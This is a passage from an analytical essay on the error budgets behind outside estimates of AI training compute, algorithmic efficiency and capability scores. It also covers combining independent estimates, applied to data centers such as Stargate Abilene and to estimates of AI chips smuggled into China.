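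| Input | Interval factor (×/÷) | Contribution | Result if its error is halved | Result if it is known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site | 2 | 41% | 2.45 | 2.28 |
| Duration | 1.7 | 24% | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| IT power | 1.54 | 16% | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 14% | 2.77 | 2.72 |
| H100e per MW | 1.25 | 4% | 2.89 | 2.87 |

Halving the error in chips per megawatt barely changes the total log-spread because the rule squares each log-spread before adding. This input has about a third of the log-spread of the site share, so it has about a tenth of the variance. Removing an input that contributes a share s of the total variance multiplies the total log-spread by √(1 − s), which is about 1 − s/2 for small s. Even knowing chips per megawatt exactly would therefore narrow the total log-spread by only about 2%.

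Combining inputs shows more clearly what kind of evidence would help. If an inspector counted every chip, the errors in power and chip density would disappear, but training compute would still be uncertain by ×/÷ 2.6. If the developer instead provided reliable records of the run, showing the share of the site it used, the dates and the utilization, the factor would fall to 1.6.

The ranking depends on which quantity is being estimated. How the developer uses the site doesn't affect its capacity in H100e. For an estimate of capacity alone, power contributes 79% of the variance and chip density the other 21%, so better satellite work would narrow the estimate most.

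The ranking also depends on the analyst's guesses. The factor of 1.7 for duration could reasonably have been 1.5 or 2, which would make its contribution 16% or 35%. Chip density is at the bottom of the table only because the analyst has a fair idea of which chips are inside. If the analyst had no idea, a factor of 2 would be more appropriate, and chip density would contribute 30%, as much as the share of the site.

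### Models that are not simple products

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, extend the error budget to formulas with sums, cut-offs or either-or inputs. For a result Y and an input X:

**first-order index of X = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)**

E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. If that average moves a lot as X changes, X has a high first-order index. This index is the share of the variance that the analyst would remove, on average, by learning the true value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X. When the total index is higher than the first-order index, X interacts with other inputs.

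For the logarithm of a product, the first-order and total indices both equal the contributions in the table. The two indices differ if the analyst measures the variance in FLOP. At the illustrative site, the site share has a first-order index of 36% and a total index of 47%, because doubling the share adds more FLOP to a long run than to a short one. The five first-order indices sum to 85%, and interactions account for the other 15%. An error budget should therefore state whether it measures variance in FLOP or in the logarithm of FLOP.

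An analyst can estimate the first-order index by running the simulation twice, with the same random values for X in both runs and fresh values for everything else. The correlation between the two sets of results is the index. To get the total index, the analyst redraws only X for the second run, keeps everything else the same, and subtracts the correlation from 1.

Resolving the largest source of uncertainty narrows the range on average, but a particular answer can widen it, as OpenAI's power figure shows. With the ranges that Epoch AI uses, uncertainty about whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power contributes about 59% of the log-variance of IT power at the end of 2025. The accuracy of OpenAI's internal number contributes 40%, and rounding less than 1%. The most useful question to ask OpenAI is therefore which kind of power it meant, even though Epoch AI gives facility power only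 a 10% chance. If the answer were "IT power", the interval factor would fall from 1.26 to 1.17, but if it were "facility power", the factor would rise to about 1.30, because the analyst would then have to guess the overhead.

Sobol indices divide the variance cleanly among individual inputs only if the inputs are independent. When the errors in share, duration and utilization correlate at 0.5, about 43% of the log-variance of training compute comes from covariance between inputs and can't be assigned to any one of them. The cleanest solution is to treat the three as a single group, which contributes 88% of the log-variance.

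### Google DeepMind and Meta

The illustrative site's factors are partly assumptions, so it is worth checking whether the same pattern appears in estimates for real companies. Epoch AI calculates Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 by multiplying Google's working fleet of AI chips, 2.62 to 4.55 million H100e, by the share that DeepMind uses, 32–67%. The contributions depend only on the squared logarithms of the ratios between the ends of the ranges:

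- DeepMind's share: (ln(67 ÷ 32))² = 0.546
- working fleet: (ln(4.55 ÷ 2.62))² = 0.305

DeepMind's share contributes 64% of the log-variance and the fleet 36%. Most of the fleet's contribution comes from not knowing how many of its chips Google has installed and switched on. Uncertainty about how many chips Google owns contributes about 12% of the total, so even a complete list of Google's purchases would narrow the estimate only from ×/÷ 1.59 to about ×/÷ 1.54.

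The 32–67% range for DeepMind's overall share of Google's computing is based on two guesses, one for its share of the cloud and one for its share of the rest. Each guess contributes about a third of the log-variance of the overall share, and the correlation between them contributes the remaining third. The split of Google's computing between the cloud and other uses contributes less than 1%, partly because Alphabet's chief financial officer disclosed that it was about half and half in 2025. Epoch AI had no such disclosure for the end of 2024 and used a wider range for DeepMind's overall share, which then contributes about 72% of the spread.

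The estimate for Meta is similar but adds a term for rented computing. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, uses an estimated 33–81% of a working fleet of 1.31–2.29 million H100e. For the chips in this fleet, the lab's share contributes 72% of the log-variance and the fleet's size contributes 28%. Meta may also have rented up to about 279,000 H100e from cloud companies. Because the model adds this amount rather than multiplying by it, contributions to the spread of the final total have to be measured in absolute units, not logs.

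| Source of uncertainty in Meta's total, end of 2025 | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|
| Lab's share of Meta's own chips | 65% |
| Size of the working fleet | 25% |
| Rented capacity | 8% |
| Interaction of share and fleet | 2% |

Rented capacity has by far the largest relative uncertainty of the three inputs, since it could be zero. But it adds little to the total's spread, because its median is only 91,000 H100e out of almost a million.

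Evidence about the lab's share comes from financial statements and industry gossip, and satellite images can't improve it. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Commentators on a podcast guessed that 50–60% of its chips ran recommendation systems, and the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about half of Meta's added computing capacity in 2025 to the AI lab. If an analyst trusted those remarks enough to narrow the lab's share to 40–60%, the factor for Meta's own chips would fall from 1.7 to 1.4, and fleet size would become the largest contributor to the spread, at 65%. An error budget is useful only for choosing what to investigate next, and the analyst has to recalculate it after every improvement.

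Anthropic is different because it rents its computers and Epoch AI counts all of them, so there is no company-wide fleet to divide up. Total power therefore contributes 81% of the log-variance and chip efficiency 19%. All three estimates are of capacity, so to estimate the compute of a single training run, an analyst would still have to guess how much of that capacity the run used, and for how long.

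### Adding algorithmic efficiency

So far the budget covers only the steps up to training compute. The next step multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms to get effective compute, and published estimates of how fast that efficiency improves differ by a surprising amount.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects several of the older estimates. In one, the gain for language models is 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5× a year. According to a later critique, the true total may be about ten times smaller, or 2× a year, because the most efficient models also tended to be the biggest, which makes the two effects hard to separate. For image recognition, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Parshall's threefold gain is near the top of this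 group.

Ho and colleagues get higher numbers from their combined capability scale. Their central estimate is 6× a year.

| What the estimate tracks | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2–2.5× |
| Capability scores of the best models | 6× |
| Capability scores of the most efficient models | 9× |
| The same two measures, using only Llama 3.1 to judge the effect of compute | 20× and 30× |

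The estimates for language models up to 2023 mostly concern pretraining. A capability score also rises when a developer teaches a finished base model to reason through problems, and the 6× figure includes that gain as better algorithms. The 9× figure is based on the models that get the most capability out of their compute, even if they aren't the best overall. An analyst has to pick the figure that matches the question. An outsider estimating how well a model could perform should include the gains from reasoning, but those gains don't belong in a comparison of pretraining runs.

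The 20× and 30× figures come mostly from a fragile calculation. Ho and colleagues measure how much capability rises with compute inside a family of models that share the same algorithms and data, then attribute the rest of the progress to algorithms. Capability rises less with compute in Meta's Llama 3.1 family than in the two earlier Llama families, so using Llama 3.1 attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and are more suspicious of its results, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Across all three families, the plausible range is 1× to 50× a year.

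For the illustrative site, the developer is one year ahead of the reference recipe, with a median efficiency of 3. An interval factor of 5 gives a range of 0.6 to 15. At the low end, the developer's algorithms are somewhat worse than the reference, and at the high end they have improved almost as fast as the Llama 3.1 figures suggest. The factor of 5 is an assumption, but a much smaller one would be hard to defend given the published estimates.

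An interval factor of 5 gives a log-variance of (ln 5 ÷ 1.645)² = 0.957. Adding the 0.430 from training compute gives 1.387, so effective compute has an interval factor of 6.9. With a median of 1.45e27 FLOP, the 90% interval runs from 2.1e26 to 1.0e28.

| Input | Contribution to effective compute | Interval factor if it is known exactly (×/÷) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 69% | 2.9 |
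| Share of the site | 13% | 6.1 |
| Duration | 8% | 6.4 |
| IT power | 5% | 6.6 |
| Utilization | 4% | 6.6 |
| H100e per MW | 1% | 6.9 |

Algorithmic efficiency contributes more than twice as much variance as the other five steps combined. Knowing the site's power exactly would reduce the overall factor only from 6.9 to 6.6, and knowing all the training compute exactly would still leave it at 5. Halving the error in algorithmic efficiency would reduce it to 3.8. Algorithmic efficiency would still contribute most of the variance if its error factor were 3 (51%) or 10 (82%) instead of 5.

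The analyst can shrink this error by choosing a more recent reference recipe. Efficiency relative to the reference is the yearly gain raised to the power of the developer's lead in years, so the lead multiplies the log-spread. If the yearly gain is uncertain by ×/÷ 2, relative efficiency is uncertain by ×/÷ 4 for a two-year lead, but only by ×/÷ 1.4 for a six-month lead. However, the analyst also has to know how good the recent recipe is, and may be wrong about the length of the lead.

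### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying training compute by a single efficiency factor assumes that better algorithms help a small run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the benefit of some of the most important improvements depends on the size of the run.

Their experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. They trained versions of both at several sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

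Other improvements depended less on model size. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several changes made to the Transformer since 2017, efficiency fell by a similar factor at every model size they tested. The combined gain from these changes was modest, at less than 10×.

At the compute levels of 2023, two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the algorithmic progress that the study could account for, measured in logarithms. The larger was the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which contributed a factor of 352. The other was a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, which contributed a factor of 3.7. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size, because both figures rest on long extrapolations. The first extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller than those of 2023, and the second from formulas for how models improve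 with size.

Scale dependence links the error in algorithmic efficiency to the error in training compute. Suppose efficiency relative to the reference rises with training compute to the power of 0.2. Effective compute is then proportional to training compute to the power of 1.2, because training compute affects it both directly and through algorithmic efficiency. An error of ×/÷ 2.9 in training compute therefore contributes a factor of ×/÷ 3.6 to the error in effective compute, and the interval factor for effective compute rises from 6.9 to 7.9. Treating the two steps as independent would make the interval too narrow.

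The strength of the link depends on the reference recipe. If both the reference and the developer's model are ordinary Transformers, the experiments suggest that the efficiency gap is nearly constant and the exponent is close to zero. The exponent of 0.2 would be more appropriate if the developer had found a new design that improves faster with scale, or if the reference were very old. An outsider looking at a small cluster also risks an upward bias in effective compute, because an efficiency gain measured on the largest models may be too high for a small training run.

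Multiplying the gains from a list of known improvements can also overstate algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7×. Together, the same changes gave only 7.9×, so the product overstates the total by a factor of 2.7, apparently because some improvements solve part of the same problem. A wider interval around 21.7× wouldn't correct this error, because the error is always in the same direction.

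### From effective compute to a capability score

An interval of ×/÷ 6.9 sounds hopeless, but capability rises much more slowly than compute. Ho and colleagues model a family's capability score as a straight line on a log scale:

**score = slope × ln(effective compute) + constant**

Multiplying compute by a given factor adds the same number of units wherever the model starts. The average slope in the three Llama families is 0.168 units for each natural-log unit of compute. Since ln(6.9) is about 1.94, an error of ×/÷ 6.9 in compute becomes 0.168 × 1.94 = ±0.325 units.

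Those units are hard to interpret, but Epoch AI uses the same approach with a more convenient scale for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale they score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals 20 ÷ 0.84 = 23.8 ECI points. The illustrative site's error is then ±0.325 × 23.8 = **±7.7 ECI points**, and a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 9 points.

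One check on the conversion is to compare yearly improvement on both scales. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which converts to about 13 points. Epoch AI measures an improvement of 14 points a year on the index itself since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models.

The slope is less certain. It comes from twelve models trained by one company, and it varies from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, so the error could be anywhere from ±5.5 to ±9.2 points. Scores from a September 2026 version of the index suggest that the error could be larger still. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took about ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion. It scored 15 points higher, while the published slope for Llama 2 implies a gap of 11. At that rate the error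 would be almost ±13 points. The same comparison for the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, which are closer in ability to today's models, gives ±6.7 points.

An error of ±7.7 points is still large in practice. It equals about six and a half months of progress at the pace of the best recent models. The full width of the interval, about 15 points, is the difference between OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon that the research organization METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that relationship still held, ±7.7 points would correspond to a time horizon about three times longer or shorter.

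The effect on a single test depends on how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI rates two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, as equally difficult, at 145.4 on its scale. An outsider whose median estimate for a model was also 145.4 would expect it to score 50% on each. An error of 7.7 points in either direction would change the expected score to 35% or 65% on WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, and to about 16% or 84% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A rule about what a model can do on a particular test may therefore be much harder to check from outside than one about general capability.

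#### Skipping effective compute

An outsider who only wants a capability score can avoid some of the error by not calculating effective compute. Ho and colleagues calculate efficiency gains by dividing the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute by the slope, then converting the result from a logarithm to a factor. Converting effective compute back to a score multiplies by the slope, so an error in the slope cancels if the analyst uses the same slope both times.

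Because of the cancellation, the published figures look much more consistent when expressed as capability than as compute. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 slopes imply efficiency gains of 4× and 20× a year in compute. The same data give capability gains of about 6 and 9.5 points a year at fixed compute.

Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about 2 to 12 points, after including all their sources of uncertainty. If we treat this range as a 90% interval, a lead of exactly one year has an uncertainty of ±4.8 points. The error in training compute adds ±4.3 points. Independent errors in points combine by the square-root rule, as errors in logarithms do, so the total is ±6.4 points instead of ±7.7. Algorithms still contribute the most, but their share of the variance falls from 69% to 55%, so learning more about the training run becomes more useful.

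#### How precise is the index itself?

The index also has errors, because each model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks and the results are noisy. In November 2026 Epoch AI began calculating these errors with a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the data. The method estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026).

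Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, so neither has any uncertainty. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. This shared reference makes models near the anchors look very precisely measured and those far away less so. The effect was already visible in Epoch AI's intervals from September 2026, before the change of method:

| Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
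|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |

The illustrative site's interval of ±7.7 points is more than twice as wide as Claude Fable 5's and almost seven times as wide as GPT-5.1's. It is closer in width to the interval for LLaMA-7B, a small 2023 model that scores far below both anchors. Even the best chained estimate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

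Some choices in the new method could move the scores by more than the intervals suggest. Its formula can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. That is plausible for a model that has saturated many tests. Either 99.9% or 99.99% could stand in for a perfect score, but on the index's log-odds scale the gap between them is as large as the gap between 50% and 91%. An analyst comparing a building with the index would need to check whether the conclusion holds with a different cut-off.

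The index also requires at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. If a developer keeps a new model secret, outsiders have no such results and can use only the chained estimate, which has a much wider interval.

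## What does a second estimate of the same quantity add?

In a chained estimate, an error at any step carries through to the result. An analyst can sometimes estimate the same quantity a second way, for example from what a developer spent on computing instead of from the electrical power of its data centers. If the two estimates rely on different evidence, their errors partly cancel, so combining them gives a more precise estimate than either alone.

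The usual way to combine them is a weighted average of their logarithms. If the errors are independent and the first estimate has weight w, the variance of the average is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ², so the method is called inverse-variance weighting. For any number of estimates with medians mᵢ and log-spreads σᵢ:

**ln(combined median) = Σ(ln mᵢ ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)**

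**combined σ² = 1 ÷ Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)**

Combining two independent, equally precise estimates gives a log-spread √2 times smaller than that of either one. Suppose a permit provides a second estimate of the illustrative site's power, independent of the satellite images and also uncertain by ×/÷ 1.54. The factor for power falls to 1.36, but the factor for training compute only falls from 2.94 to 2.81, because most of the uncertainty is about how the developer uses the site. A second independent estimate of training compute, also uncertain by ×/÷ 2.94, would reduce that factor to 2.1. A second estimate therefore helps most when it avoids the most uncertain steps of the first.

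The combined log-spread doesn't depend on how well the estimates agree. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 20 produce an interval just as narrow as two that are identical. Before combining estimates, an analyst should therefore divide the difference between their logarithms by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the result is much above 2, at least one estimate probably has a problem that its interval doesn't cover.

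### Six sources on Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power per building, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports, and others were based on the cooling equipment or the chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, about a tenth below the geometric midpoint of the range, because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent.

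A later disclosure supports that choice. In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW each, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats as IT power. Dividing 147 MW by 1.4, Epoch AI's default ratio of facility power to IT power for sites like this, gives a similar figure, 105 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a correspondingly small correction to the whole site's projected IT power, from 843 to 824 MW, or about 2%.

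Six independent estimates, each with the satellite model's factor of 1.54, would have a combined factor of 1.19. The highest of six such estimates is typically almost twice the lowest, but at Abilene the ratio was only 1.37. Either the sources were unusually good or some of them derive from the same engineering plans. Oracle's figure has the same ambiguity, since it exactly matches an earlier one from Crusoe, the site's developer. If the errors of six sources have a correlation of 0.5, the six are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and the combined factor is 1.39.

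### OpenAI's spending and OpenAI's power

A second estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity uses spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI converts these totals into a rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the hourly rental price of an H100e.

The first step is the weak one. If spending grew at a constant exponential rate, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, 50% more than its total for that year. If spending grew in bursts, the annual spending rate at the end of 2024 could have been quite different.

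| Date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) | Combined by inverse variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) | 412,000 H100e (323,000–526,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.70 million H100e (1.36–2.13 million) |

At the end of 2024, one estimate is a third higher than the other. That gap is 0.8 of the standard deviation expected for the difference, and two sound estimates with these intervals would disagree by at least that much about 40% of the time. Epoch AI uses the power model alone for both years, because OpenAI disclosed its power directly and the spending model needs more assumptions. Combining the two estimates would have reduced the uncertainty only a little, with the factor for 2025 falling from 1.32 to 1.25.

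The close agreement for 2025 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI chose the power model's inputs partly by whether the resulting chip count seemed plausible. Both estimates probably leave out Microsoft's own capacity for running OpenAI's models, since OpenAI didn't pay for it, so they could match exactly even though both omit that hardware.

Spending and power give conflicting pictures of Anthropic's compute. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power at the end of the year was about 74% of OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's memo to investors. Scaling OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e by the spending ratio would give Anthropic about 730,000, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. A third source supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses alone supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and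 Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips. The spending and power figures could both be accurate if, for example, Anthropic used cheaper chips or grew late in the year.

### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI could estimate the same total once from the chips diverted and again from the chips that reached buyers.

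**Diversion.** The first route starts from indictments and press investigations. The cases Epoch AI collected for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for 89% of that computing capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centers contained. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The model therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro hardware and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total by about a fifth in case the reports are inaccurate.

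The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the proportion of smuggling that becomes public. With the midpoint of each range, the estimate by hand is:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 620,000 H100e

The simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects AI chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The report's main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the footnote's interval, since 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%.

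With that range, the detection rate accounts for about 67% of the log-variance of the diversion estimate. Knowing the detection rate exactly would reduce the interval factor from 3.0 to 1.9. Other search methods could detect far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is around half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case.

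**Resale.** The second route multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters had counted them. Annual sales per vendor range from 204 to 12,000 chips, this time as a 95% interval. The model then scales up the total to include chips that buyers imported directly, assuming that 57–96% of chips went through the market.

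Much of this route comes from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Sales per vendor are uncertain by about ×/÷ 5.5 at the 90% level. If a simulation drew one average and applied it to every vendor, the total would be uncertain by the same factor. If it drew a separate number for each of 75 vendors, high and low sellers would offset each other, reducing the factor to about 1.3. Epoch AI considers the first interval unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow. Its model combines a market-wide shock with separate variation for each vendor.

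Splitting a year into periods can cause a similar problem. From April to July 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, which made smuggling more attractive. Epoch AI therefore split 2025 into periods before, during and after the ban. If it had drawn the three periods independently, their errors would have partly canceled, and 2025 would have looked better known than 2024 only because it was split. For example, if three equal periods were each uncertain by ×/÷ 3, their total would be uncertain by only about ×/÷ 2. To prevent this, Epoch AI multiplied all three periods by the same random yearly shock. It set the shock's log-spread to 0.5 so that the spread for 2025 matched the spread for 2024.

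The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Four ways to combine the two routes

The diversion and resale estimates agree well. Their medians differ by a factor of 1.3, which is 0.3 times the standard deviation expected for the difference. The combined interval depends on the method.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Interval factor (×/÷) |
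|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 3.0 |
| Resale alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 3.2 |
| Averaged draws (Epoch AI's method) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 2.3 |
| Inverse variance, independent errors | 605,000 | 274,000–1.34 million | 2.2 |
| Average of logarithms, errors correlated at 0.5 | 609,000 | 231,000–1.61 million | 2.6 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 607,000 | 195,000–1.93 million | 3.1 |

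Epoch AI repeatedly draws one value from the diversion estimate and one from the resale estimate, then takes their weighted average. It gives diversion more weight because that evidence includes specific quantities from indictments, but the combined median is closer to the resale estimate. The average uses absolute amounts of compute rather than their logarithms, so the long upper tails have more influence. The means of the two distributions are about 660,000 and 890,000. A weight of about 60% on diversion reproduces the published median.

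Averaging draws assumes that the two errors are independent and that a high draw from one route should offset a low draw from the other. Inverse-variance weighting makes the same assumptions on the log scale, and also assumes that both intervals have the right width and that neither route is biased.

In a mixture, the computer takes each draw from one of the two routes, chosen at random. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that this method suits an analyst who believes that one of the distributions is correct but doesn't know which. If the two distributions are identical, the mixture is exactly as wide as each of them, so their agreement doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

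Multiplicative methods such as inverse-variance weighting have the opposite weakness, because a single overconfident source can dominate the result. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show this with 16 climate scientists' estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Most of the estimates were consistent with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but one scientist gave a very narrow distribution that ended at 1.0°C. A Bayesian combination, which multiplies the distributions, gave a range of 0.7 to 1.0°C, the only values that every scientist had considered possible. A mixture of the same distributions kept most of its probability between 1 and 5°C, with a small extra peak near 0.5°C.

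For the smuggling estimate, it seems most reasonable to treat the two routes' errors as partly shared. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, but they amount to only about 9,200 H100e. The overlap may be larger, because the chips the *Financial Times* saw on sale in mid-2025 may be among those in the Supermicro indictment. Overlap makes the second route less informative, but it doesn't count chips twice, because Epoch AI averages the routes instead of adding them. Both routes also depend on which chips smugglers preferred. Epoch AI's totals imply 1.42 H100e per smuggled chip, while earlier estimates imply about 1.20. Using the lower figure would reduce both routes' estimates by about 16%, so comparing them would not reveal an error in this ratio.

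Other published estimates add less information than they would if they shared no sources. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Pooling this with Epoch AI's 660,000 as if the two were independent would give an uncertainty factor of 1.9. But ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024, which also inspired Epoch AI's resale model, so the pooled result would count the same guesses about vendors twice.

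Customs records are a better candidate for a third route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. The gap covers only one country, so it can suggest a rough minimum but not a total. It may also include the missing Megaspeed chips, because the company's data centers are in Malaysia.

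### Errors outside the interval

Cross-checks are often most useful for finding mistakes that the uncertainty interval didn't account for. When Epoch AI applied its model of evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. A crude estimate of how much power fits into a building of that size showed that this was unrealistic. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

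Pooling two estimates can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose one estimate of a site's power is 1,500 MW, another based on floor area is 300 MW, and the analyst gives both an uncertainty factor of 1.54. Inverse-variance weighting would produce 670 MW, with a 90% interval of about 490 to 910 MW that excludes both original estimates. If the uncertainty factors were right, a fivefold disagreement would occur by chance only about once in 70,000 comparisons, so the sensible response is to find out which estimate is wrong.

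Epoch AI's original estimate of the compute at Huawei's data center in Wuhu was wrong about which chips the site contained, so more estimates of the site's power would not have corrected it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reduced the compute estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The earlier estimate assumed that the site contained only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The revised one includes four types of chip, among them 83,600 Nvidia H20s.

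A second estimate can also reveal bookkeeping errors. Chips counted by owner should add up to chips counted by sales. Until April 2026, Epoch AI's estimates of who owned the world's AI chips failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts the resulting excess at about one million H100e, or 5% of the total. The two counts matched after the correction.

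Two common mistakes put an estimate off by a factor of exactly two. One comes from Nvidia's data sheets, which normally list a chip's speed "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. That speed is double the one that applies to most training. The other comes from counting GB200s. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s.

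A power estimate can catch the naming error. Epoch AI puts 50,000 of these chips in the first building at Abilene, and at 2.09 kilowatts each they would need about 104 MW, close to the building's 103 MW. If the number referred to superchips, the building would need twice the power it has. The same check can't detect a sparsity error, because that changes the assumed speed of the chips but not their number or power use.

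### How reliable are published error bars?

The intervals in this field are too new to have a long record of how often they contain the true value. Physics has such a record, and it isn't encouraging. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of a 1986 paper, describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron. It was wrong by 0.6%, or three of its reported standard deviations, because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. A later example is more troubling for anyone who relies on agreement between sources. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

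Henrion and Fischhoff counted how many new results fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones. If errors followed a bell curve, 2% would. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the proportion for physical constants was between about 10 and 40%.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found the same pattern in several fields. The table shows the chance that results disagree by more than two or five times their stated uncertainty.

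| Data | More than 2 times | More than 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

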